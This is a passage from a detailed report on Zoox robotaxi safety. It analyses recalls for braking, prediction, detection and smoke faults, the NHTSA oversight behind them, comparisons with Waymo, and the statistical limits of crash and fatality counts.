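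The other crash, in May, is less clear. A Highlander "briefly braked to a stop" as it entered an intersection, and a car hit it from behind just as it started moving again. Platform Aeronaut lists a minor injury. The description doesn't mention a cyclist or motorcyclist, so there is no particular reason to think the old fault had returned. But Zoox had also left the cyclist out of its first report on the Las Vegas crash, so the omission doesn't prove much.

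Complaints of hard braking surfaced again in 2026, this time from people inside the cars. On 27 August, TechCrunch published an investigation into injuries among Zoox and Waymo test drivers, using data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency. Other outlets soon repeated its findings, so their articles add little independent evidence.

Richman's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026) reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. Sixteen were among Waymo's driving contractors and up to eight were at Zoox, according to Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026). Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* lists sprains, back pain and whiplash, and says the test vehicles included modified Highlanders.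 Some of the stops may have been justified. One Waymo driver missed 175 days of work after the car braked hard for children in its path.

The Zoox drivers' accounts are more troubling. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reports that some described abrupt braking for nonexistent road debris. In other cases, an internal problem shut down the whole automated system and the car stopped suddenly, which drivers called a "nogo" event. Current drivers told TechCrunch that the Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, at almost any speed, as Richman also reports. Zoox responded that it takes worker injuries seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven.

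These do not appear to be the faults that Zoox recalled in 2025. In April 2024 the software detected real people but misjudged what they would do or how strongly to respond. Braking for imaginary debris is a detection failure, often called phantom braking, and The Robot Report points out that Tesla owners have sued over similar behavior. Some of the Zoox injuries from 2024 could have involved the recalled software, since the Highlanders used it until the end of July that year. That software cannot explain the drivers' complaints about July 2026.

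Sudden stops after a system fault had also happened before. In February 2024, two months before the motorcycle crashes, a Highlander was turning right in San Francisco when an unexpected fault made it brake, and the car behind ran into it. No one was injured, according to the report, which is also on Platform Aeronaut. The crash fell outside NHTSA's definition of a relevant incident because the Highlander had not been braking for another road user, and the 2025 recall did not cover that kind of stop.

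## Do the later recalls show one recurring weakness?

Zoox filed four more recalls between May 2025 and July 2026. They followed a crash with a car at a driveway, a robotaxi that started moving beside a fallen scooter rider, dozens of unnecessary lane crossings, and a robotaxi that drove into smoke at a fire. No single technical fault explains all four. The driveway crash resembles the 2024 braking because the software wrongly predicted what another road user would do, but most of the other faults have different causes. Critics have a stronger case against Zoox's testing, since the company learned of each fault from events on public roads.

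### The car at the driveway

On 8 April 2025 an empty robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) traces the crash to how the software handles a car that creeps out of a driveway toward the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The software may predict, with too much confidence, that the car will keep going into the lane. The robotaxi then plans its path based on that prediction and cannot respond in time when the car does something else.

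Zoox found that this would happen only above 40 mph but did not explain why. Stopping distance is probably part of the reason. A vehicle that brakes at 0.7 g needs about 13 meters to stop from 30 mph and about 23 meters from 40 mph, so a slower robotaxi has a better chance of recovering from a wrong prediction.

Zoox stopped all its driverless vehicles to investigate. Two days later, after confirming the speed threshold in simulations, it restarted service in areas where the top speed was below 40 mph and kept the faster Las Vegas routes closed. It installed new software on 16 and 17 April, resumed driving everywhere, and filed the recall on 1 May. The recall covered 270 vehicles, including robotaxis and Highlanders. The oldest affected software dated from 1 August 2024, so Zoox had been using software with this fault for about eight months before the crash.

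### The fallen scooter rider

A week after that filing, on 8 May, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into an empty, stopped robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move. It did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision.

The cause, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), was that a vehicle moving at less than 0.5 meters per second (about 1 mph) could lose track of a person lying at certain spots immediately next to it. The vehicle might then drive off without detecting the person. Zoox described the circumstances as rare and said the software was very unlikely to lose track of someone at higher speeds. It also said that a separate system detects impacts and alerts the teleguidance staff.

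The San Francisco event raises doubts about that backup because the robotaxi moved after the scooter hit it. Zoox did not say whether the impact detector missed the collision or the alert reached staff too late for them to hold the vehicle.

Of the four faults, this one could have caused the worst injuries. In the 2023 Cruise crash, the driverless car started moving again with the pedestrian underneath it and dragged her along the street. Zoox therefore had about a year and a half of warning that a robotaxi must not lose track of a person on the ground beside it.

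Zoox again stopped all driverless operations, this time for 13 days. It tested a fix on both kinds of vehicle, met with NHTSA several times, and installed the new software on 21 May. It filed the recall the next day. The recall again covered 270 vehicles and software dating back to 1 August 2024.

### Sixty-two lane crossings

On 26 August 2025 a robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped temporarily in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox began looking for similar cases and by 5 December had found 62 in which a vehicle crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection, an average of more than four a week. None led to a collision, but Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) acknowledges that an oncoming driver might not notice or react to a stopped robotaxi in time.

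Zoox named three causes:

- The software mislabeled double-parked vehicles. Zoox gave no example, but software that takes a car waiting in a queue for a parked one may try to drive around it.
- The vehicle's route changed unexpectedly. A late change can leave a vehicle in the wrong position for its next turn.
- The vehicle tried to avoid blocking cross traffic in an intersection and did so badly.

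Zoox reported no pause in service and was expanding. It opened its Las Vegas service to the public 15 days after the wide turn and admitted its first riders in San Francisco in November, while it was still investigating. Zoox could argue that the crossings had caused no crashes and that it was discussing them with NHTSA throughout. But nobody outside the company can judge whether it was reasonable to keep driving, because the filing does not include the vehicles' mileage, how many of the 62 crossings ended with a vehicle stopped in front of oncoming traffic, or how many happened with passengers on board.

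The repair also took two attempts. An update on 7 November dealt with only some of the crossings. Zoox developed a second update in December, installed it on the 19th and filed the recall three days later. The recall covered 332 vehicles of both kinds, with software dating back to 13 March 2025. eWeek's *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls 332 US Vehicles Due to Software Glitch* described the problems across the industry as "repeated safety failures."

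### The smoke-covered fire scene

The fifth recall came after Zoox and Uber announced their agreement in March 2026 and before Uber began offering Zoox rides in November. On 20 June an empty robotaxi drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not yet marked with traffic cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with help from a teleguidance staff member, and first responders placed cones across two of the three through-lanes.

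The federal filings do not name the city. IT之家's *感知系统缺陷导致车辆冲进火场，亚马逊召回105辆Zoox无人出租车* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, places the event in Las Vegas. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* states that the robotaxi interfered with the emergency. Zoox listed impeding first responders as a risk of the fault but did not say whether this robotaxi had delayed anyone.

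Zoox told NHTSA about the event on 25 June, as its demonstration exemption required. Its safety committee decided on a recall on 7 July, and the company filed it the next day, before finishing the new software. It installed the update on 15 July and amended the filing on 16 July. In the original filing published by NHTSA, Zoox wrote that the update "enhances existing capability," so the robotaxi could apparently already detect some smoke, but not reliably enough. News coverage instead described the update as adding smoke detection.

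The filing also lists only software in use since 23 April 2026. The April release may have made the robotaxi worse at handling smoke, or Zoox may simply have listed the versions it was still using. Zoox did not discuss older versions.

More troublingly, the amended filing, also published by NHTSA, shows that Zoox strengthened its measures for keeping robotaxis away from active fires only after it had decided on the recall. For 17 days after the incident, its robotaxis apparently relied on the same software and precautions that had failed on 20 June. The year before, Zoox had twice stopped all its driverless vehicles, each time after a single event, though it could answer that it had found no other event like the one on 20 June.

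Zoox's recall after a robotaxi drove into smoke and fire covered the 105 robotaxis but not the Highlanders, which the three previous recalls had included. Zoox did not say why it left them out. Perhaps the Highlanders were running different software, or Zoox expected their safety drivers to stop before reaching a fire. Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, incorrectly describes the recall as covering all Zoox's autonomous vehicles.

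### NHTSA's letter about first responders

On 8 July, the day Zoox filed, NHTSA's administrator wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) cited vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognize flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases." It told developers to focus their resources on the problem and promised to meet with them by the end of the month. It also threatened enforcement against any that failed to address significant safety concerns.

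The letter did not name a company. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* suggested the details pointed toward Waymo, which has the largest fleet. The Zoox event also fits the description, and NHTSA had known about it for 13 days.

Several news reports say the letter came before the recall. CarScoops (2026) wrote that the recall came "just days after" the warning, probably because it was counting from the amended filing. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), the agency's acknowledgment of the recall, gives 8 July as the date of Zoox's report. The safety committee had made its decision the day before, so the public letter probably did not cause that decision. NHTSA may still have influenced Zoox in private, because the two had been discussing the event since late June.

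The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) took the letter as a sign that scrutiny was increasing along with innovation. NHTSA was trying to encourage both. Its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, quoted from the warning, then listed rules the agency had proposed to update and exemption programs it had streamlined.

### The five recalls compared

The table includes the 2024 braking recall for comparison. The last column counts from the Las Vegas motorcycle crash for that recall, and from the earliest event Zoox described for each of the four later recalls.

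| Recall | First event | Fault | Vehicles | Pause in driverless service | Fix on all vehicles | Filed | Days from first event to filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E019 | 24 April 2024 | Unnecessary hard braking | 258 | Interim measures | 7 November 2024 | 13 March 2025 | 323 |
| 25E029 | 8 April 2025 | Wrong prediction about a car at a driveway | 270 | 2 days in full, 9 days on faster routes | 17 April 2025 | 1 May 2025 | 23 |
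| 25E037 | 8 May 2025 | Losing track of a person lying beside the vehicle | 270 | 13 days | 21 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 14 |
| 25E090 | 26 August 2025 | Unnecessary lane crossings | 332 | None reported | 19 December 2025 | 22 December 2025 | 118 |
| 26E044 | 20 June 2026 | Failing to detect heavy smoke | 105 | None reported, interim measures | 15 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 18 |

For the smoke recall, the count is 18 days to the original filing and 26 days to the amended filing of 16 July. The 18-day figure is fairer because Zoox formally told NHTSA about the defect in the original filing.

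The vehicle counts add up to 1,235, but this total counts many vehicles more than once because Zoox repeatedly recalled much the same fleet. The largest single recall covered 332 vehicles. The software dates show that a vehicle on the road in late March 2025 could have had the driveway, fallen-rider and lane-crossing faults at once, and it would count in three recalls. The drop from 332 to 105 does not mean that the fleet shrank, because the smoke recall left out the Highlanders. Its 105 robotaxis are about twice as many as Zoox had when it opened to the public in September 2025.

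Zoox filed much faster after the braking dispute, but the type of fault also affected how long it took. It filed within 23 days of each of three single, striking events: the driveway crash, the fallen rider and the smoke. The lane crossings were a repeated fault, and the first wide turn might reasonably have looked like an isolated mistake. Zoox spent months counting the crossings and looking for their causes.

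The date of the fix matters more to people on the road than the date of the filing. Zoox took 9 days to correct the driveway fault, 13 for the fallen-rider fault, 25 for the smoke and 115 for the lane crossings. Replacing the braking software on both fleets took 197 days, so the 2024 delay affected the repair as well as the paperwork.

Zoox stopped its driverless vehicles after both events in the spring of 2025, before it had opened to the public, but reported no pause for either of the later recalls. One possible reason is that the later events were less dangerous, since neither the lane crossings nor the smoke led to a collision. Another is that a pause is more disruptive once customers depend on the service. Zoox doesn't explain in its filings how it decides whether to pause.

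### Is there a common technical cause?

Automated driving software generally has to do three things. It detects and tracks what is around the vehicle, predicts where other road users will go, and plans a path and speed. Problems at any of these stages can look similar from outside, but they call for different repairs. The faults behind the five recalls can be sorted roughly as follows:

- **Prediction:** The software expected the car at the driveway to keep moving. In one of the two situations in the braking recall, it wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcyclist coming up from behind.
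- **Detection:** The software lost track of the fallen rider and failed to respond properly to heavy smoke. Mislabeling double-parked vehicles also belongs here, because it concerns what the software took an object to be.
- **Planning:** Unexpected route changes and clumsy attempts to clear an intersection caused some of the lane crossings. The other situation in the braking recall probably fits here too. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reports that the software might have reacted "overcautiously" to a cyclist in or near a crosswalk, which suggests that it had seen the cyclist and responded too strongly.

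The driveway fault is the closest match to the 2024 braking. Both involved a wrong prediction about another road user and led to a collision. But in 2024 a Highlander braked unnecessarily, while in 2025 the robotaxi failed to avoid a collision. Making the software generally quicker to brake might have reduced the driveway problem but made unnecessary braking worse.

The dates suggest that the recalls may be more closely linked. On 30 July 2024, Zoox updated the Highlanders to correct the hard braking, and the driveway and fallen-rider recalls both cover software dating from 1 August. Software that brakes less readily for a predicted conflict might also respond later when a prediction turns out to be wrong. However, Zoox did not connect the updates in its filings, and the timing may be a coincidence.

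Such side effects do occur. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software that made its cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this happened only after a release that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software misjudged the cars as blocking the bus and moved them to let it pass.

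A broader theory is that Zoox's software is not cautious enough when it lacks information. At the driveway it relied too heavily on an uncertain prediction. In San Francisco it started moving after losing track of a person who had been right beside it, and at the fire it drove into smoke that hid the road ahead. If this theory is right, fixing the individual faults would not remove the underlying weakness, which could cause another failure in an unfamiliar situation.

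The theory is plausible but hard to test. It doesn't fit the 2024 braking, where the software was too cautious, and it accounts for few of the lane crossings. Almost any driving mistake can look like overconfidence in hindsight. To settle the question, investigators would need to see how the software handles uncertainty across many situations, including those that ended well. Zoox treats its technical explanations of the system's perception and prediction as confidential.

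Zoox has not yet issued two recalls for the same behavior, although its first attempt to stop the lane crossings was incomplete. If one fault had caused all the recalls, the same behavior would probably have returned after an update. On the public evidence, Zoox has had problems at every stage of its driving software, and prediction errors account for only some of them.

### Weak testing or a low threshold for recalls?

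Frequent recalls could mean that Zoox releases software before testing it well enough, or that it reports problems other companies would quietly fix.

There is good evidence that Zoox's threshold for issuing a recall is fairly low. Neither the smoke nor the lane crossings led to a collision, and the smoke recall was based on one event in an empty vehicle. The robotaxi in San Francisco did not touch the fallen rider. In each of the four filings, Zoox wrote that it had acted "voluntarily and proactively."

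But the company set this threshold after NHTSA had pressed it for months about the hard braking. It also discussed the fallen rider, the lane crossings and the smoke with NHTSA before filing those recalls. Of the four filings, only the driveway one mentions no contact with NHTSA beyond the required crash report. Zoox probably became more willing to file partly because it had learned what NHTSA would consider a defect.

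The evidence of weak testing is stronger. Zoox had been using the driveway software for about eight months before the crash, and the fallen-rider software for about nine months before its event. It had been using the lane-crossing software for more than five months before the wide turn, and the smoke software for about two months before the fire. Neither simulations nor test drives had led Zoox to correct these faults in time.

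The situations were also not especially strange. Drivers often creep out of driveways and stop. People who fall off scooters may end up lying next to the vehicle they hit. Keeping to the correct side of a lane line at an intersection is basic driving. Smoke thick enough to hide a fire scene is less common, but NHTSA was right that a city taxi will eventually encounter an emergency.

The driveway crash is the most revealing case. Zoox confirmed the speed threshold in simulation within two days of the crash, so its simulator could evidently represent the situation well enough once engineers knew what to look for. The difficulty was choosing the right situations to test beforehand, or noticing that the result was dangerous.

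Recalls, however, show only the faults that reached the road, not those that engineers caught in testing before a release. If Zoox had caught hundreds, missing four or five would look much less alarming. It would also help to know how many incidents Zoox reviewed without issuing a recall. If there were many, its threshold for a recall would not be as low as the recalls suggest.

A low threshold for filing recalls can explain why Zoox filed one after finding a fault, but not why its vehicles were on the road with that fault. The record therefore supports some confidence that Zoox is willing to report problems, but less that it can anticipate them.

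### How Waymo compares

Waymo has had the same difficulty, despite having a much larger fleet and years more driving experience. It filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

Waymo's filing times were similar to Zoox's. Its first known school-bus event happened on 22 September 2025, 79 days before the date on its recall filing. In April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day the company restricted where its cars could drive, a faster precaution than Zoox took after the smoke. NHTSA dates Waymo's report to 1 May, 11 days after the event.

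Waymo took longer to issue a recall over freeway construction zones. Cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, and seven entered closed lanes around San Francisco on 18 May, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). NHTSA dates that report 12 June, 62 days after the first event. As with Zoox, the single event led to a recall much sooner than the repeated behavior did.

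The construction problem then came back. Waymo had put new software on all the affected cars by 29 June, but eleven more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred the company from the state's freeways (Chen, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After They Drove Into Closed Freeway Lanes*). Waymo announced the new recall on 20 November (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). It kept all 4,488 vehicles off freeways while it worked on a better remedy. A second recall, announced the same day, concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand.

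Waymo's school-bus fix may have failed too. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the agency began examining whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA had happened after Waymo finished installing the new software. In December 2025, before the freeway recalls and this query, eWeek credited Waymo with "significantly more stability" than Zoox, while noting its school-bus recall.

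Waymo's experience weakens the case that Zoox's recalls reflect unusual carelessness. It also shows why a completed software update should not count as a fix until the vehicles have driven much farther. Zoox does not appear to have filed another recall between July and early December 2026, but with 105 robotaxis at the last count, it has had far fewer chances than Waymo to find out whether its corrections work.

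## What crash counts can say about Zoox's risk

Zoox's vehicles have been in dozens of reported collisions. Most were minor, and none is known to have been fatal. But this record can't yet show whether the robotaxi is safer than a human driver. The robotaxi had driven about 3 million miles by August 2026, which is enough for a rough comparison of everyday collisions but far too few to compare deaths. Even the rough comparison is hard, because Zoox gives its mileage only in occasional round numbers and most crash totals combine the robotaxi with the Highlanders.

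### Miles and collisions so far

The most detailed public figures come from California, where Zoox files reports with the state utilities commission that regulates passenger services. According to Platform Aeronaut, Zoox carried about 72,000 passengers on 60,000 trips there in the first half of 2026. Its vehicles drove about 333,000 miles for the service, including 120,000 with passengers on board. Monthly passenger numbers rose from 6,562 in January to 16,047 in June. The totals include some rides with a safety driver, which made up about 1.5% of the trip records for the second quarter.

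Zoox also tests in California, where it drove 1,213,646 test miles in the 2025 reporting year, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. The reporting year runs from December to November, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (California DMV, 2026). The collision list published by California DMV (2026) contains 40 Zoox reports for the same twelve months, or about one for every 30,000 test miles. The state required a report of any collision that damaged property, however slightly. Its list doesn't separate robotaxis from Highlanders.

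In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal reports to identify 53 Zoox crashes on public roads from July 2021 through December 2024. They judged that ten were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. They classed none of the 53 as driverless, so these crashes mainly show how the software performed under supervision.

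More recent federal reports do include driverless robotaxis. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* lists a crash involving a stationary robotaxi in Austin in July 2026, and two in June involving Highlanders moving at 3 and 7 mph. Because the reports include the vehicle model, anyone can separate the two fleets' crashes. Matching those crashes to the miles driven in the same city and period is harder, since no federal rule requires all operators to publish their mileage.

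### Crashes that led to no recall

Other drivers often run into automated vehicles that are standing still. In *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to sort 970 California collision reports from all companies. Rear-end crashes involving a stopped automated vehicle were the largest group, at 27%. Teoh and colleagues thought the automated vehicle was probably the main contributor to only 14% of the more serious crashes in their federal sample.

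Several Zoox crashes fit this pattern. In January 2025, a robotaxi was double-parked with its hazard lights on, waiting for its next ride, when a car making a U-turn scraped its fender, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-9963*. In April 2026, a Zoox Highlander was waiting at a red light when a car reversed out of a parking spot toward it. The Highlander honked, but the car hit its door, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-15063*. Zoox wrote both accounts, and the other drivers might describe the crashes differently.

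But a crash in which someone else hits a Zoox vehicle can still be partly Zoox's fault, as the 2024 braking showed. In October 2025 a Highlander braked for an oncoming car that had suddenly accelerated into a left turn, and the car behind ran into it, causing a minor injury, according to Zoox's account in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-13121*. In February 2026 another Highlander "came to an abrupt stop" just after a left turn in San Francisco and was also hit from behind, with no injuries. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-14152* describes the stop without giving a reason for it. A simple count would not distinguish this crash from the first, in which the Highlander had a good reason to brake.

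Some reported crashes happened while a person was driving. In Miami in November 2025, a safety driver had taken over from the software and begun to cross an intersection when the Zoox Highlander and a motorcyclist crashed. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-13377* lists the automated driving system as engaged because it had been in use within the 30 seconds before the crash.

The most disputed crash happened in San Francisco on 17 January 2026, when a robotaxi hit the driver's door of a parked 1977 Cadillac. The driver, a street-outreach worker, was getting out and reportedly hurt his hand. His manager told Mission Local (2026) that he had been trying to open the door when the Zoox struck it. Zoox said he had "suddenly opened" the door into the robotaxi's path, and that its vehicle had identified the opening door.

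Both accounts could be true, although SFist (2026) treated them as conflicting. Judging the robotaxi's driving would require knowing how long the door had been open and how much room the vehicle had left beside the parked cars. The crash smashed the Cadillac's door and cracked the robotaxi's glass doors, so it was more than a light touch. Careful drivers watch for opening doors when they pass parked cars, but they cannot always stop in time.

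SFist also mentions a collision with an e-bike rider in San Francisco in April 2025, four days before the Las Vegas driveway crash. California's list includes a Zoox collision on that date. Zoox did not recall its software over either the car door incident or the e-bike collision. A recall requires a defect, and a well-designed vehicle can still be in a crash, so the lack of a recall isn't necessarily a failure.

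### Why the raw counts mislead

The federal reporting rules changed on 16 June 2025, while Zoox was preparing to open to the public. Since then, a company has not had to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its own if the damage is under $1,000 and there are no other serious consequences, such as a tow or a hospital visit. Companies had to report such crashes before, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The scraped fender of January 2025 might not appear in the data if it happened today. A fall in Zoox's federal reports after June 2025 would therefore not show that its driving had improved. California adopted the same reporting rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), so its figures have a similar break ten months later.

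The federal files also contain duplicates and gaps. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from all companies and found 977 separate incidents. Companies had redacted nearly all the written accounts, some of them completely. Zoox commonly redacts street names, which makes it hard for an outsider to look at the intersection and judge what a human driver would have done.

About half of human drivers' crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Robotaxi companies report their crashes far more consistently because they risk penalties if they don't.

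Zoox's 40 California collisions work out at 33 per million test miles. If only 10 in 53 were serious enough for a police report, as in the federal sample, Zoox had about 6 police-reported collisions per million miles. Human drivers in the San Francisco area had 2.4 per million miles on ordinary streets, according to Teoh and colleagues. Comparing that figure with all of Zoox's collisions, including any that were too minor for a police report, makes Zoox's rate appear almost 14 times as high.

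That is still more than twice the human rate, which gives some reason for concern, but the adjustment depends on just ten crashes from earlier years. Some of the 40 collisions may also have happened while a person was driving, and the human figure includes suburbs that are quieter than central San Francisco. Zoox's true rate could plausibly be close to the human one or several times higher. The Zoox figure also covers both fleets, so it can't be used as a crash rate for the robotaxi.

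Human crash rates vary by location too. In the four urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, the rates ranged from 2.4 per million miles around San Francisco to 4.6 around Phoenix. A national average would also include rural roads and freeways, which have little in common with the Las Vegas Strip.

### What four collisions can show

A small number of crashes gives only a rough estimate of risk, even if every crash is counted. In its 2024 braking investigation, NHTSA concluded that Zoox's vehicles had contributed to four collisions. If such collisions happen independently and at a steady average rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, a more than ninefold range. Four or more collisions would happen 2.5% of the time if the expected number were 1.1, and four or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time if it were 10.2.

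This uncertainty also makes it harder to tell whether Zoox's update worked. Suppose Zoox drove the same distance again, in the same conditions, without another such collision. If the update had made no difference, the chance of that would be 2% if four collisions were expected, but a third if 1.1 were expected. Counts of hard braking are better evidence because a vehicle brakes hard much more often than it crashes.

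NHTSA investigated because two of the four collisions happened within days of each other, and a cluster that attracts attention may exaggerate the underlying crash rate.

### What an absence of deaths can show

Estimating the death rate takes simpler math but many more miles. If the average death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so a company with no deaths in *n* miles can be 95% confident only that its rate is below 3/*n*.

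The US rate was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and closer to 1.1 in 2025, according to early federal estimates. A company would need 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below 1.2, and about 270 million to show that it is below 1.1.

Three million miles without a death would only show that Zoox's death rate is below 100 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 80 times the 2024 national rate. Even a fleet with ten times the national death rate would have about a 70% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

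Zoox went from about 1 million miles in March 2026 to 3 million in August. At that pace, it would need about 50 years to reach 250 million. Its federal exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). A fleet of 5,000, each driving about as much as the 105 robotaxis Zoox had in July, could drive that far in little more than a year, but regulators would have to allow that expansion before they had the evidence from those miles.

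Less serious crashes are more common, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. The table uses the human crash rates from Teoh and colleagues, which exclude freeways. The fatal rate counts each driver in a fatal crash, so it isn't directly comparable with the national death rate.

| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 3 million miles at the human rate | Expected in 50 million miles at the human rate | Waymo's count in about 50 million driverless miles |
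|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough for a police report | 4.06 | 12 | 203 | 64 |
| Known injury | 1.49 | 4.5 | 75 | 14 |
| Fatal | 0.022 | 0.07 | 1.1 | 0 |

Three million miles is therefore enough to learn something about ordinary crashes. If Zoox's robotaxis had been in four crashes serious enough for a police report, the 95% range of 1.1 to 10.2 would exclude the 12 expected at the overall human rate, but not the seven expected at San Francisco's lower rate. Zoox could already publish a useful comparison if it also gave the mileage in each city.

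### The evidence for Waymo

The evidence on Waymo is much stronger because it publishes its driverless mileage, which allowed Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate for it but not for Zoox. They read the crash reports and compared the more serious crashes with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% range, 60% to 75% lower). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

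The result depends on which crashes the researchers left out. Waymo reported 372 driverless crashes that met the researchers' basic criteria. Counting all of them would give about 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human police-reported rate. But the researchers had good reason to exclude the minor ones, and they were probably cautious in doing so, since even among the crashes they felt sure a reasonable person would report, only 68% of the records mentioned police involvement.

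Waymo's advantage was smaller in San Francisco, where its rate was 35% lower than the human rate. In Austin its rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it had driven little there. Even 50 million miles were too few to settle some important questions, such as how Waymo compares with human drivers on the more serious crashes with cyclists. Its cars were in three of these, 19% more per mile than human drivers, but the 95% range was from 62% fewer to almost four times as many.

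Waymo had since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety page. That is more than the 250 million in the example above, but the formula there does not apply because it assumes zero deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In its June update, Waymo estimated that it had been in 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. It now drives more than 4 million miles a week, more than Zoox's robotaxis had covered in total by August.

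None of this shows that Zoox is as safe as Waymo. The companies have different software, sensors and vehicles, and the study did not include Las Vegas, Zoox's main market. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to new Waymo locations. Companies can differ widely. For example, about 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough that a person might have called the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Zoox's share was 19%, but that figure doesn't measure how often its vehicles crash, and they had safety drivers.

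In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) was skeptical of people who expect Waymo, Tesla and Zoox alike to transform road safety, and argued that the answer to the title's question was not yet known. The IIHS study, published six months later, makes that view harder to defend for Waymo's everyday crashes, but it still seems right for Zoox.

### What Zoox has published

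Zoox's 2021 safety report left out the company's fleet size and total mileage, but Mark Rosekind, then a safety executive at Zoox, said it intended to release collision information soon, according to The Verge Today. The safety case published by Zoox (2026) explains its method in detail but does not give the results.

The method estimates the average number of miles the robotaxi will drive between collisions, between injuries and between deaths. It counts harm to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and accounts for mistakes by remote staff. The estimate must meet the company's target before Zoox releases any software that affects safety.

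Outsiders can look up most of the human crash data behind the target and question the method, but they cannot check whether the robotaxi meets it. Zoox does not quantify its aim of being "significantly safer" than human drivers, and it discloses neither its estimate nor the robotaxi's actual number of crashes. Parts of its exemption application are also hidden from the public because Zoox asked NHTSA to keep them confidential.

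Zoox's Qi Hommes expressed high confidence in these predictions to Axios. That confidence is reasonable for collisions if the actual count was close to the predicted one. It is less convincing for injuries, and the prediction for deaths must rest almost entirely on simulation and on assumptions about how often less serious crashes turn fatal.

A good average also wouldn't rule out a rare but dangerous fault. Zoox acknowledges that its main measure doesn't adequately cover rare situations, so it tests some of them separately in simulation, where the robotaxi must do at least as well as a typical human driver. Zoox hasn't published those results either.

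California's new rules should make some of this easier to check, if the state publishes what it collects. In August 2026, companies began filing monthly reports that include the miles they drive in testing and how often their vehicles brake hard. The braking rule, as the DMV described it in February, covers only roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, which leaves out many San Francisco streets. The rules also do not apply in Las Vegas, the only city where Uber customers can currently ride in a Zoox.

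## How safe is a cabin where passengers face each other?

Crash counts measure how often robotaxis collide, not how well they protect the people inside. The robotaxis in the driveway, scooter and smoke events were all empty, so those events provide no evidence about injuries to passengers. The available evidence, which comes from physics, laboratory tests and Zoox's own statements, suggests that riding backward is not dangerous in itself. Backward-facing seats protected people well in tests at moderate speed, but tests at higher speed broke ribs and pelvises. Zoox has installed an elaborate set of belts and airbags but has not published detailed crash-test results. Its federal exemption probably excuses it from fitting sun visors and standard airbag labels but not from the crash tests, though NHTSA designed those tests mainly for people who face forward.

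### Who has questioned the seating

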